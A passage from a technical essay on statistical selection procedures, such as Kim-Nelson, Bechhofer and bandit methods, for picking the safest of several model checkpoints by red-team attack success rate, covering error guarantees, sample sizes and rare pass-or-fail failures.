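In the example, only B is that close to A. C trails A by four points, and the same calculation with a lead of 0.04 gives C less than a 0.01 percent chance of beating A. D's and E's chances are far smaller. The bound on the total error is therefore about 1.3 percent rather than 5 percent, so if the scores were normal, the procedure would pick A at least 98.7 percent of the time.

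### When the best leads by less than δ

All of this depends on A leading by at least two points, which the developer cannot know. Two neighbouring snapshots of one training run could easily be closer than that.

Kim and Nelson address this case in their 2003 tutorial. After running the procedure on five inventory policies, they concluded that, without prior knowledge, the winner was either the true best or "within $1 thousand of the true best policy, with 95% confidence". Their δ was $1 thousand, so they were in effect claiming good selection, a property that Bechhofer's procedure has.

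The proof above doesn't establish good selection. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, state that the published proof of good selection for the Kim-Nelson procedure is incorrect, as is the proof that Pichitlamken and colleagues gave for their generalization.

The difficulty appears if A, B and C instead have attack success rates of 8.0, 9.0 and 10.1 percent, with δ still at two points. B is now a good selection, but C is not. The proof limits C's chance of eliminating A, because A leads C by more than δ. But A leads B by only one point, so the proof doesn't limit B's chance of eliminating A. Once A is gone, C only has to eliminate B to be selected, and B's lead over C is also less than δ.

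Hong and Nelson (2005) argued that their minimum-switching procedure makes a good selection because it is at least as likely to eliminate all the bad candidates as the best candidate is to beat every one of them. Their argument overlooks the case where the best candidate is eliminated before it can beat them all. In 2018, Hong and Zhong identified this case as the main obstacle to a proof for traditional fully sequential procedures. A near-best rival can eliminate the best candidate with fairly high probability, and the procedure then continues without any statistical guarantee.

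Adding good candidates can make a good selection less likely under some procedures, and Eckman and Henderson built a contrived one to show this. It takes somewhat more scores than Bechhofer's procedure would and selects the top candidate if its average is clearly ahead. If the top two averages are close, it discards both and picks at random from the rest. The correct-selection guarantee holds because a candidate that leads by δ nearly always has an average clearly ahead of the others. But if two candidates tie for best, their averages are often close, and the procedure then discards both.

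No sensible developer would use that rule. One sufficient condition for ruling out such behaviour is that a procedure's estimates for any group of candidates don't depend on the true means of the candidates outside the group. Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures meet this condition when the candidates' scores are independent. The Kim-Nelson procedure doesn't, because making one candidate safer can change how long the others stay in the comparison and which candidates eliminate which.

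Another sufficient condition, which Anthony Hayter proposed in 1994, is that improving one candidate never raises another's chance of selection. Hayter found a simple procedure that violates this condition, though it seems that any reasonable procedure should satisfy it. The procedure tests A, B and C on some prompts each, drops the one with the lowest average, and then tests the other two so heavily that the better one is practically certain to win. If A is the safest and C the least safe, A loses only if B and C both outscore it in the first stage. If C becomes a little safer but is still the worst of the three, B and C go through together more often, and B wins when they do, so B's chance of selection rises.

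This example does not undermine good selection, since B is better than C. Eckman and Henderson prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that improving a candidate never raises the chance of selecting one that is worse than it. Nobody had verified either condition for the Kim-Nelson procedure when they wrote. Their companion tutorial, *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (2018), lists good selection for both Paulson's procedure and Kim and Nelson's as an open question.

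Some sets of means need no further proof. With only two candidates, either the better one leads by δ and the original guarantee applies, or both are good. Larger contests are also covered if every rival is within δ of the best, or none is. The unproved cases have at least one good rival and at least one bad candidate, which could easily be true of a set of checkpoints from one training run. Eckman and Henderson offer no example in which the Kim-Nelson procedure falls short, and they think many procedures may have the property even though nobody has proved it. I expect the Kim-Nelson procedure is one of them, but a developer can't cite the 95 percent as a theorem when the gaps are unknown.

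The missing proof also affects the choice of δ. A developer who would accept any checkpoint within two points of the best should be able to set δ = 0.02. But if the guarantee applies only when the best leads by at least δ, the developer may be tempted to choose 0.01 to cover more cases. Eckman and Henderson warn that this makes a procedure needlessly conservative.

### Procedures with a proof of good selection

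Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, prove that their procedure selects a candidate within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true means are. It splits α into two parts, typically 2.5 percent each, and uses one part for screening, which runs for a limited number of batches. The limit for elimination is wide enough that the best candidate survives screening with probability 97.5 percent, even if some rivals are exactly as good. By contrast, the Kim-Nelson triangle closes to a point, so the Kim-Nelson procedure must eventually choose between two tied candidates, however little evidence separates them.

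Candidates that survive the screening enter the same kind of second stage as in NSGS, based on Rinott's procedure, which uses the other 2.5 percent of the allowed error. If the best candidate is still present, the final choice is within δ of it with the required probability. The two parts of the error add up to α.

The theorem requires scores that are normally distributed and independent, both within and between candidates. Checkpoints can meet the independence requirement if each gets its own random prompts, but not if they share prompts. The procedure can handle very large problems, and Ni and colleagues solved one with more than a million alternatives in under six minutes on about a thousand processor cores.

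Zhong and Hong instead repaired Paulson's procedure. They made the limits widen instead of close, stopped every comparison at the round where Paulson's triangle would have ended, and selected the surviving model with the highest average. A near-best model then has little chance of eliminating the best one early. A second version handles unknown and unequal variances and allows shared prompts.

The repair requires extra evaluations, mostly on close rivals. For very small α, the expected number of prompts for a rival that trails by g is (g + λ)/(g − δ + λ) times as large as under Paulson's procedure. With λ = δ/2, this factor is 3 for a checkpoint two points behind, like B in the original example, 1.67 for C, and only 1.13 for E.

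Ma and Henderson (2017), in *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection*, keep an upper and a lower confidence limit for every candidate instead of eliminating any. Their procedure stops once the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit minus δ.

A guarantee can also be proved without assuming normal scores. Eckman and Henderson describe a method from Even-Dar and colleagues for independent scores between 0 and 1. It takes (2/δ²) ln(2k/α) scores from every candidate and picks the one with the highest average. For the five checkpoints, that is about 26,500 prompts each, compared with roughly 2,100 to 4,400 for Bechhofer's procedure.

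### What the guarantee leaves out

Correct selection and good selection only describe how the winner compares with the other checkpoints, so the developer can't infer from either how safe it is. The winner's final average is a rough guide at best, and it will tend to make the checkpoint look safer than it is, because the checkpoint won partly through good luck. A release decision needs a separate measurement of the winner's attack success rate.

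The guarantees also don't limit how bad a wrong choice can be. The 95 percent guarantee would still hold if the developer shipped E, which is 17 points worse than A, in one run out of twenty. In the example this almost never happens, because nearly all of the wrong choices are B, but that depends on the particular gaps between these models. Eckman and Henderson leave how bad wrong selections are in general as an open research question.

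The 95 percent applies over many repetitions of the procedure, so it isn't the probability that this particular winner is the best. The developer will probably run the procedure only once, and single runs can end with very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose the developer knows that either A or B is better by exactly two points and at the start thinks each equally likely to be the better one. The 95 percent guarantee is the same whenever A wins, but the odds that A really is better depend on when it wins. To win at round 1,000, when the triangle is still wide, A must have suffered at least 23 fewer successful attacks than B, and the odds that it is better are then about 280 to 1. At round 3,000, a lead of three attacks is enough, and the odds are only about 2 to 1.

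To get a probability for a particular run, the developer would need a Bayesian method. Such a method starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible sets of true means before testing, and updates it with the scores. Eckman and Henderson (2022) study procedures that repeatedly recompute quantities such as the probability that a candidate is within δ of the best. These procedures can stop when that probability is high enough, but it is only as trustworthy as the prior and the statistical model of the scores.

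## How many evaluations does it need, and do other methods need fewer?

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the Kim-Nelson procedure needs about 3,600 evaluations on average to choose among the five checkpoints, while Bechhofer's single-stage procedure needs about 10,500. The difference depends on how early the weaker checkpoints are eliminated, and a short calculation gives the average round at which each is eliminated.

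### When a rival drops out

The triangle for two checkpoints closes at round h²S²/δ², which is round 3,257 for A and B. Most contests end much sooner. If A's true lead over a rival is Δ, the running sum of their paired differences rises by an average of Δ per round, so the average path meets the triangle's upper limit when

Δr = h²S²/(2δ) − rδ/2.

Solving for r gives

r = h²S²/(δ² + 2δΔ).

Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016), in *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best*, call this the mean path approximation. Perng proved in 1969 that it gives the right average for Paulson's procedure as α approaches zero, and Fan and colleagues say the proof extends easily to triangles like Kim and Nelson's.

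The approximation also works well at α = 0.05. By Wald's identity, the average sum at the end of a contest equals Δ times the average number of rounds. If A almost always wins, that average sum is almost exactly the upper limit, so setting Δ times the average number of rounds equal to the upper limit gives the same formula. Hong (2006), in *Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Selection Procedures with Variance-Dependent Sampling*, ran a known-variance version of the procedure on ten simulated systems whose means were spaced δ apart. It took 2,601 observations on average, and the formula gives 2,640. When all nine rivals trailed the best by exactly δ, it took 6,098, and the formula gives 6,000.

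The table shows the formula's results for the five checkpoints, with n0 = 50 and the true variances. The procedure has to keep evaluating A until it eliminates B, the last other checkpoint, so A gets as many evaluations as B.

| Checkpoint | A's lead | Evaluations, δ = 0.02 | Evaluations, δ = 0.01 | Bechhofer, δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1,090 | 2,610 | 2,100 |
| B | 0.02 | 1,090 | 2,610 | 2,100 |
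| C | 0.04 | 710 | 1,590 | 2,100 |
| D | 0.10 | 400 | 840 | 2,100 |
| E | 0.17 | 290 | 590 | 2,100 |
| Total | | about 3,600 | about 8,200 | about 10,500 |

Bechhofer's column uses B's variance for every checkpoint. A cautious developer who planned for E's variance would need about 22,000 evaluations.

More than half of the Kim-Nelson evaluations go to A and B, and the number these two need is also the hardest to predict. The round in which the procedure eliminates B has a standard deviation of roughly 440, compared with about 50 for E, so a single run could easily use a thousand more or a thousand fewer evaluations than the average.

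The saving is smaller if the rivals are all close to the best. If B, C, D and E all had attack success rates of 10 percent, each would last about 1,090 rounds and the total would be about 5,400 evaluations, roughly half of Bechhofer's total. In practice it would be somewhat more, because A has to be evaluated until the last of the four is eliminated.

The formula fails when two checkpoints are exactly tied, because it relies on one of them being almost certain to win. For two checkpoints at 10 percent, it gives about 3,580 rounds, the point at which the triangle closes. But random noise usually pushes the sum out of the triangle long before that, and a similar calculation with the squared sum gives an average of roughly 1,850 rounds.

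### The effect of δ, k and n0

Halving δ to 0.01 multiplies the Kim-Nelson total by 2.3, while Bechhofer's quadruples to about 42,000. When the lead Δ is much larger than δ, the term 2δΔ makes up most of the formula's denominator, so halving δ only about doubles the number of rounds. Halving δ again, to 0.005, raises the Kim-Nelson total to about 17,900.

Those extra evaluations are wasted if A really leads by two points. Branke, Chick and Schmidt, in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, measured this kind of waste with KN++, the version that keeps updating its variance estimates. They gave it two systems whose means were 0.5 apart, but set δ to 0.3. With an error allowance of 2.5 percent, it picked the wrong system only 0.1 percent of the time and used 68 observations on average. About 34 would have kept the error at 2.5 percent.

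Adding weak candidates requires comparatively few extra evaluations. If the developer included five more checkpoints as unsafe as E, the larger h² would lengthen every contest, and the total would rise from 3,600 evaluations to about 6,200. Bechhofer's procedure would need about 26,400 for the same ten checkpoints. With 100 candidates, h² is only 15.9, so each contest lasts twice as long as it does with five.

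The first-stage sample n0 matters mainly when it is very small or very large. With n0 = 10, the five checkpoints need about 5,100 evaluations, because h² is larger to allow for a poor variance estimate. An n0 from 100 to 300 gives a total of about 3,400. With n0 = 1,000, the first stage alone takes 5,000 evaluations, most of them on checkpoints that the procedure could already have dropped. In Hong's simulations, estimating the variances from ten observations raised the average total from 590 to 788 for two systems, and from 6,098 to 10,232 for ten systems in the slippage configuration.

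### Procedures that try to sample less

Hong's simulations also show that the guarantee is conservative. With ten systems spaced δ apart, Hong's sequential procedures found the best at least 99 percent of the time, although the target was 95 percent. Frazier (2014), in *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection*, set out to remove the part of this conservatism that comes from adding up pairwise errors.

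Frazier's Bayes-inspired indifference zone (BIZ) procedure calculates the probability that each survivor is the best, assuming that all the survivors were equally likely to be the best at the outset and that the best leads every rival by exactly δ. It drops a candidate when its probability becomes very low, and stops when one candidate's probability is high enough. If every score has a variance of 0.09 and δ is 0.02, each additional successful attack multiplies a candidate's odds by exp(−0.02/0.09), or about 0.80. With only A and B, A would reach the required odds of 19 to 1 once it had 14 fewer successful attacks against it than B. For two candidates with the same known variance, the Kim-Nelson limit on this difference starts at 20.7 and doesn't fall below 14 until about round 670.

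This calculation treats all the survivors together, so Frazier doesn't need to add up pairwise errors. According to *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, the resulting bound on the worst-case error is exact for a continuously observed path and almost exact for one observed round by round.

Dieker and Kim also compare all the survivors at once. They add up the squared distances between each survivor's running total and the average of those totals, and drop the candidate with the lowest total when this sum crosses a threshold. In their experiments with known, equal variances and many systems, their method needed less than a third as many observations as the Kim-Nelson procedure. BIZ performed almost identically in the slippage configuration, with about the same saving.

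Dieker and Kim's method has no proven guarantee. They can approximate the chance that the best candidate is eliminated first, but each later comparison starts from where the previous one ended, and they leave controlling the errors in these later comparisons as an open problem. They also consider BIZ a heuristic when variances are unknown and unequal, as they are for the checkpoints. Their method requires independent scores, so the checkpoints couldn't share prompts. The largest savings came with hundreds or thousands of systems. With five checkpoints, adding up the four pairwise errors wastes far fewer evaluations.

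Hong tried to save observations by sampling noisier systems more often. For two systems, the most efficient split is in proportion to their standard deviations. When one system's standard deviation was ten times the other's, this split reduced the average total number of observations by 38.5 percent. With ten systems, the savings were between 9 and 15 percent in the configurations with unequal, unknown variances.

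Evaluating noisier checkpoints more often saves little when scores are pass-or-fail. A's standard deviation is 0.27, B's is 0.30 and E's is 0.43, so the best split would save about 5 percent of evaluations between A and E, and less than half a percent between A and B. As long as all the attack success rates are below one half, the safest checkpoint has the least noisy scores. The rule then gives more evaluations to checkpoints that will soon be eliminated and fewer to those that must stay, which Hong identifies as its weak case.

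Fan and colleagues designed a procedure that doesn't use δ. When a random path has no drift, its typical distance from its starting point grows roughly in proportion to √t, and the law of the iterated logarithm limits even its largest excursions to slightly more than that. If the path has any drift, its distance eventually grows in proportion to t. If the procedure's limits widen at a rate between these two, a tied pair will probably stay inside them forever, while a pair with any difference will eventually leave, probably on the correct side. In the general version of the procedure, this guarantee holds in the limit as α approaches zero.

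They compared this procedure with KN++ on 20 systems whose means were 0.5 apart, asking for a 95 percent chance of correct selection.

| Procedure | Average observations | Correct selections |
|---|---|---|
| KN++, δ four times the true gap | 264 | 70% |
| KN++, δ twice the gap | 550 | 91% |
| KN++, δ equal to the gap | 1,371 | 100% |
| KN++, δ half the gap | 3,247 | 100% |
| KN++, δ one eighth of the gap | 14,700 | 100% |
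| No indifference zone | 2,816 | 99% |

Running without δ took 81 percent fewer observations than using the smallest δ in the table, but about twice as many as using a δ that matched the gap.

Fan and colleagues' procedure would be a poor choice for the five checkpoints. On the average path, it would eliminate E near round 120 and D near round 325, sooner than the Kim-Nelson procedure would. But C would last until about round 1,860 and B until about round 7,400, for a total of roughly 17,000 evaluations. The developer can cap the run by setting a tolerance, and the procedure returns the leader if it reaches the cap. Fan and colleagues prove that this leader is within the tolerance of the best with the required probability, again as α approaches zero. This is the good-selection guarantee that nobody has proved for the Kim-Nelson procedure. With a tolerance of two points, however, the cap for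 A and B is about round 7,400, which is about when B would be eliminated anyway.

A newer paper, *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection*, proposes two procedures that avoid adding up pairwise errors and make the indifference zone flexible, while still letting the user monitor every candidate continuously.

### Best-arm identification

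Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem under the name best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate model corresponds to one machine's arm, and evaluating the model once corresponds to pulling that arm.

In the fixed-confidence version of the problem, the developer sets the permitted chance of error and samples until the evidence is strong enough, as in the Kim-Nelson procedure. In the fixed-budget version, the developer sets the total number of evaluations and tries to minimize the chance of error. This suits a team with limited computing time before a release, but the team can't also demand a 95 percent chance of success, because the budget may be too small to distinguish models that are close in safety.

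Many bandit methods put a confidence interval around each candidate's average score and eliminate a candidate when its interval lies entirely below another's. Kim and Nelson's triangle instead sets limits on the difference between two candidates, using an estimate of that difference's variance. Fan and colleagues point out that the bandit methods need a known bound on how much the scores can vary. Pass-or-fail scores lie between 0 and 1, so they always have such a bound, and the bandit methods' error guarantee then holds without assuming normality.

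That protection can be very expensive. A simple textbook rule allows each average a margin of

√(ln(4kn²/α)/(2n))

on either side after n evaluations, and eliminates a checkpoint when it trails another by more than two margins. On average, E would trail by that much near round 1,400 and B near round 149,000, compared with 290 and 1,090 under the Kim-Nelson procedure. The rule has to allow for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25, and it has no δ to tell it which differences to ignore. Bandit researchers have sharper intervals than this one, but they still have to pay something for covering every possible distribution.

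Many bandit methods also give more evaluations to the candidates that look best, instead of giving every survivor the same number. Branke and colleagues found that equal allocation is ideal for two systems with equal variances but inefficient for more than two. In their tests with ten systems, Bayesian methods that allocated observations unevenly needed far fewer of them than KN++ for the same error rate, and this advantage grew with the number of systems.

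The leader should get extra evaluations because its average enters every comparison. Suppose A leads four equally good rivals and all the scores have the same variance. Giving A twice as many evaluations as each rival makes the comparisons most precise for a given total, and takes 10 percent fewer evaluations than an equal split with the same precision. But a developer can't just add this to the Kim-Nelson procedure. Even Hong's more flexible version doesn't let the sampling rule depend on the observed averages, because the proof would no longer work. The Bayesian methods that Branke and colleagues favoured don't guarantee an error rate for every set of means.

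### Tests on language models

Two research teams have tested adaptive selection on language models, and both report that it needs far fewer evaluations. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) starts from UCB-E, a fixed-budget bandit method. UCB-E repeatedly evaluates the model whose average score plus √(a/n) is highest, where n is the number of evaluations that model has had. A larger constant a makes the method favour rarely tried models more.

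Their own method, PULSE, also predicts whether each model will answer each question correctly. It describes every model and question with a short list of numbers, then combines the model's list with the question's to make the prediction. These predictions can be wrong, so PULSE uses the real scores to correct the average for any bias. Good predictions reduce the noise in a model's estimated score. Bad ones don't systematically push the score up or down, and PULSE is designed to give them little weight.

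Tolochinsky and colleagues used stored results for about 4,400 models on six benchmarks. They trained the predictor on the older half of the models and ran the selection on subsets of 1,000 from the newer half. They chose each subset so that the best model led by about one, two or three percentage points. PULSE needed up to 46 percent fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model in 95 percent of runs. A variant that treated the predictions as real scores performed worst in every setting.

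The 95 percent here is a measured success rate. The researchers already had every model's score on every question, so they could check when each method began to succeed that often. A developer with new checkpoints wouldn't have those scores, so they couldn't tell when a method had reached 95 percent.

PULSE has a theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of success for a given budget, but the theorem applies only if the parameter a is small enough relative to the unknown gaps. For a budget of T calls and m models, a can be at most 25(T − m)/(36H), where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the models, with the smallest gap Δ counted twice. For the five checkpoints, H is about 5,760. Even with a million calls and perfect predictions, the lower bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. PULSE would probably do far better in practice, but the developer would have to rely on experiments instead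 of the theorem.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method designed to save labels instead of model calls. It starts with every candidate's response to every query. It then selects the query where the models most likely to be the best disagree most, obtains a label for it, updates each model's probability of being the best, and repeats. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, it needed fewer labels to identify the best model than the strongest competing method did, with savings ranging from 14.9 percent on Russian-English translation to 81.8 percent on summarization.

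This could help a developer who pays experts to judge the responses. If A and B fail independently, they get different scores on only about 16 percent of prompts, and labels on the other 84 percent don't help tell them apart. But Select-LLM finds disagreements by measuring how similar the responses are, so two refusals with very different wording can count as a disagreement. It also doesn't reduce the number of model calls, because all five checkpoints have to answer every prompt first. If the judge is a cheap model, there isn't much labelling cost to save.

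Select-LLM has no guarantee of correct selection and no rule for when to stop. Durmazkeser and colleagues leave both to future work. They also assume that the reference answers are reliable, and they didn't test the method with language models as judges.

Neither team used safety scores. PULSE's six benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, and Select-LLM's datasets cover similar abilities along with translation, summarization and image questions. Neither team compared its method with the Kim-Nelson procedure either. The 46 percent saving is relative to UCB-E, so it can't be applied to the 3,600 evaluations the five checkpoints need.

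### When the prompts run out

So far the evaluators have been able to draw as many fresh prompts as they like. Real red-teaming sets are often limited. For example, Oathout and colleagues used 1,849 prompts. The comparison between A and B would usually finish within that number, but in some runs the evaluators would run out of prompts first.

Tolochinsky and colleagues build this limit into their method, PULSE, which never gives a model the same question twice and estimates the model's average over the benchmark itself. Once a model has answered every prompt, its average is exact. The uncertainty also shrinks faster along the way, since after n of N prompts the variance of the average is (N − n)/(N − 1) times what it would be with unlimited prompts. If A and B both finish the pool, the evaluators can compare their totals. All this assumes that a repeated prompt would get the same response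 from the checkpoint and the same verdict from the judge.

The Kim-Nelson triangle is wider than it needs to be for such a pool. Suppose A's attack success rate on the 1,849 prompts is exactly two points lower than B's. After the last prompt, A must then be 37 successful attacks ahead, whatever order the prompts came in. A path with a fixed endpoint like this has less freedom to wander to the wrong side. For a lower limit that starts a distance c below zero and rises by δ/2 per round, the chance of ever reaching it is

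exp(−cδ/σ² − 2c²/(σ²N)),

where σ² is the variance of one paired difference. The first term is the same as with unlimited prompts, and the second is the effect of the finite pool. For A and B, c is 32.6, and the second term makes the chance about a thousand times smaller.

The developer could use a narrower triangle instead. If the variance is known, starting the limits at about 18 is enough to keep B's chance of eliminating A below 1.25 percent. The procedure would then eliminate B near round 600 rather than round 1,090.

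This saving applies only if the developer wants the checkpoint that does best on these particular prompts. Attackers won't restrict themselves to the developer's list, so the more useful target is usually the average over all the attacks that a deployed model might face. The pool is then a random sample of those attacks. If A and B fail independently, with true attack success rates of 8 and 10 percent, B will do better than A on about 2 percent of random pools of 1,849 prompts and about 13 percent of pools of 500. In those cases, a developer who runs every prompt will choose B. Repeating the same prompts won't reveal the mistake, so the red-teamers would have to write new ones.

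## Does the guarantee hold when failures are rare and scores are only pass or fail?

The Kim-Nelson proof assumes that scores are normally distributed, which pass-or-fail scores are not. Often this does little harm, because the procedure uses sums over many rounds, and a sum of independent 0s and 1s approaches a normal distribution as more are added. How close it gets depends mainly on the expected number of failures, which is the number of prompts times the attack success rate. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five or ten expected failures. Fifty prompts give five at an attack success rate of 10 percent, but only 0.05 at a rate of 0.1 percent, where evaluators would see no failures about 19 times out of 20.

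The guarantee's weakest point is the variance estimate S². With pass-or-fail scores, S² is roughly the share of first-stage rounds in which the two candidates' scores differ. For checkpoints A and B, with attack success rates of 8 and 10 percent, the scores differ in about 8 of the first 50 rounds. S² then has a standard deviation of 32 percent of the true variance, compared with 20 percent for normal scores. Very low estimates are more common than the constant h² allows for, so the bound on B's chance of eliminating A rises from 1.25 percent to about 1.9 percent. The other candidates are too far behind A to add much, so the total error stays well below 5 percent. At these rates the guarantee holds in practice, although it is no longer proven.

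The variance estimate S² is as accurate as it would be with 50 normally distributed scores once the first stage contains about 25 rounds in which the two models' scores differ. If the models fail on 0.1 and 0.5 percent of prompts, the first stage needs about 4,100 rounds.

### What happens after a clean first stage

Suppose a developer has to choose between those two models, with α = 0.05 and n0 = 50. The guarantee should apply for any δ up to the true gap of 0.004. The chance that neither model fails in the first 50 rounds is

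(0.999 × 0.995)^50 ≈ 0.74.

Every paired difference is then zero, so S² is also zero. Apart from the δ/2 that the procedure subtracts, the tolerance is proportional to S², so it is zero in this round and all later rounds. The extra caution in h² doesn't help, because it only multiplies S².

The two models are tied, so the evaluators continue, and the first round in which exactly one model fails eliminates that model. In any round, the safer model fails alone with probability 0.001 × 0.995 = 0.000995, and the other fails alone with probability 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.004995. The procedure therefore eliminates the safer model with probability

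0.000995/(0.000995 + 0.004995) ≈ 0.166,

or about one time in six. Multiplying by 0.74 gives an error of 12.3 percent from this path alone, when the developer asked for at most 5. Since δ doesn't appear in the calculation, choosing a smaller one makes no difference.

The version of the algorithm that Goldsman and colleagues print does even worse. It calculates the round at which the triangle closes and, if that comes before n0, stops immediately and picks the model with the highest first-stage average. When S² = 0, it stops at round 50 with both models' averages perfect. If the developer breaks such ties with a coin toss, they lead to the wrong choice in 37 percent of all runs.

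If one of the models does fail in the first stage, the variance estimate is too high instead of too low. A single failure in 50 rounds gives S² = 0.02, more than three times the true variance of 0.006, and the only smaller value S² can take is 0. With S² = 0.02 and δ = 0.004, the procedure takes about 2,000 rounds on average and almost never makes a mistake.

The problem also arises at less extreme rates. The lowest break rate per attempt in Gray Swan's competition was 0.3 percent. If a model with that rate faced a rival at 0.7 percent, the same path would give an error of 18 percent.

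### Repairing the variance estimate

With a longer first stage of n0 = 500, the chance that neither model fails drops to 5 percent. But a single failure in 500 rounds gives S² = 0.002, a third of the true variance. With δ = 0.004, the triangle is by then so narrow that this one failure determines which model is eliminated. Over all paths, the total error is about 5.5 percent, after at least 1,000 evaluations. A still longer first stage would bring the error below 5 percent, but the required length depends on failure rates that the developer doesn't know.

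Goldsman and colleagues suggest averaging scores in blocks, called batches, to make them more nearly normal. But splitting 500 prompts into ten batches of 50 adds no information, and the chance of seeing no failures is still 5 percent. For the batch averages to look roughly normal, each batch should contain about ten failures between the two models, which takes about 1,700 prompts per model. Ten such batches need 17,000 prompts per model before the first comparison. Kim and Nelson also warn that large batches suit fully sequential procedures badly, because the procedure can only make a decision at the end of a batch.

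The evaluators could instead recompute S² and h² in every round. The first failure then raises S² above zero before it can eliminate a model. In round r, one failure gives S² = 1/r, and with δ = 0.004 a lead of one failure is enough to eliminate a model from round 344 onwards. There is a 39 percent chance that the models' scores have differed at most once by then. In those runs, a single failure determines which model is eliminated, and one time in six it is the wrong one. The probability of error is therefore at least 6.5 percent, which is lower than 12.3 percent but still too high.

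Another repair is a variance floor, which sets a minimum value for S². *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in a UK AI Security Institute tool that decides when to stop evaluating a single model. If the model's estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the tool multiplies the width of its uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop. With the 5-point target used in the paper's experiments, the interval must therefore be narrower than one percentage point before it is multiplied. This gives rare successes more time to appear, but the factor of five is a setting the user can change and isn't derived from an error guarantee.

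A variance floor restores the guarantee if it is certain to be at least as high as the true variance. Suppose the developer knows that two models' scores differ in at most a share V of rounds. If each model fails on at most 1 percent of prompts, V = 0.02. The evaluators then replace S² with V and use h² = 2 ln((k−1)/α), the constant from Paulson's bound.

The proof no longer needs normal scores. Let D(r) be the safer model's lead in failures avoided, and consider

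exp(−(δ/V) × (D(r) − rδ/2)).

This quantity starts at 1. If the safer model leads by at least δ and V is correct, the quantity's expected value never rises from one round to the next. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has a probability of at most ε of ever reaching 1/ε. A rival can eliminate the safer model only if the quantity reaches exp(h²/2) = (k−1)/α, so each rival's chance of eliminating it is at most α/(k−1).

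For the two models with V = 0.02 and δ = 0.004, this takes about 2,500 rounds on average, or 5,000 evaluations. If the developer is wrong about V, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Procedures designed for pass-or-fail scores

Choosing the candidate with the highest probability of success is called Bernoulli selection, because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 is a Bernoulli variable. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957), by Sobel and Huyett, gave tables of the fixed sample sizes needed to make the choice. The smallest margin in the tables was 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the two models here.

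Hoel and Sobel tested sequential procedures for the same problem in *Comparisons of Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Binomial Population*, mainly with drug trials in mind. One procedure works in rounds and eliminates a candidate as soon as it trails another by a fixed number of passes. The difference between two candidates stays the same when both pass or both fail, so it follows a random walk with steps of one, and the probability of error can be calculated exactly.

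This gives a guarantee for any sample size, but the required lead must be large enough for the hardest case, in which two candidates both pass about half the time. For δ = 0.004 and α = 0.05, the lead must be 185 passes, which the two rare-failure models would need about 46,000 rounds to reach. Hoel and Sobel's simulations show the same waste on a smaller scale, with three candidates, a margin of 0.2 and a target of 95 percent. When the best candidate passed 55 percent of the time and the others 35 percent, the procedure took about 75 observations and was right in 97 percent of runs. When the best always passed and the others passed 80 percent of the time, it took about 80 observations and was right every time.

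A different sampling order works much better when failures are rare. Under the play-the-winner rule, the evaluators test one candidate until it fails, then switch to the next. They still eliminate a candidate when it trails by a fixed number of passes. A safe model has long runs of passes, so it builds its lead quickly. In the simulation where the best candidate always passed, this procedure needed 21 observations instead of 80 and chose correctly 96 percent of the time.

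For two candidates, Hoel and Sobel's equations give exact values for the error and the expected number of observations. With δ = 0.004, requiring a lead of 735 passes keeps the error at or below 5 percent for any two rates that differ by at least δ. For the models that fail on 0.1 and 0.5 percent of prompts, the error is 3.1 percent and the procedure takes about 1,270 evaluations on average, about 980 of them on the safer model. Hoel and Sobel's approximate formula gives a required lead of only 575, which is too small for such a narrow margin because the exact error at these rates would be 5.8 percent.

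Under the play-the-winner rule, each evaluation depends on the result of the last one, so the evaluators can't run thousands of prompts at once or compare the models' answers prompt by prompt. The rule is also inefficient when failures are common. In the simulations with three candidates, it used fewer observations than sampling in rounds only when the best candidate passed more than about 75 percent of the time. If every candidate nearly always fails, it could run almost forever. Schriever published a version in 1977 with a fixed maximum to prevent this.

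### Measuring the margin as a ratio

The fixed-lead procedure needs 185 passes only because δ is a difference, and a fixed difference is a much larger relative change in the failure rate when failures are rare. The developer could instead set a ratio θ and ask the procedure to select the best model whenever its odds of passing are at least θ times those of any rival. When failures are rare, this is almost the same as requiring the best model's failure rate to be at most 1/θ that of any rival.

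Levin and Robbins proposed a simple formula for this kind of elimination in 1981. If the procedure drops a candidate when it trails by r passes, the probability of correct selection is at least

w₁ʳ/(w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + w_kʳ),

where w is each candidate's odds of passing and w₁ belongs to the best. They could only conjecture that the formula held in general. Leu and Levin (1999), in *On the Probability of Correct Selection in the Levin-Robbins Sequential Elimination Procedure*, proved it. Levin and Leu (2020), in *Positivity of Cumulative Sums for Multi-Index Function Components*, extend the approach to choosing the best few candidates, with a proof that rests on a lemma they have checked by computer for up to six.

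With θ = 2 and α = 0.05, a lead of five passes is enough for two models and a lead of seven for five models. The guarantee holds however rare the failures are, but rarer failures require more rounds. Choosing between two models takes about 470 rounds if they fail on 1 and 2 percent of prompts, and about 4,700 if they fail on 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

### Betting against a hypothesis

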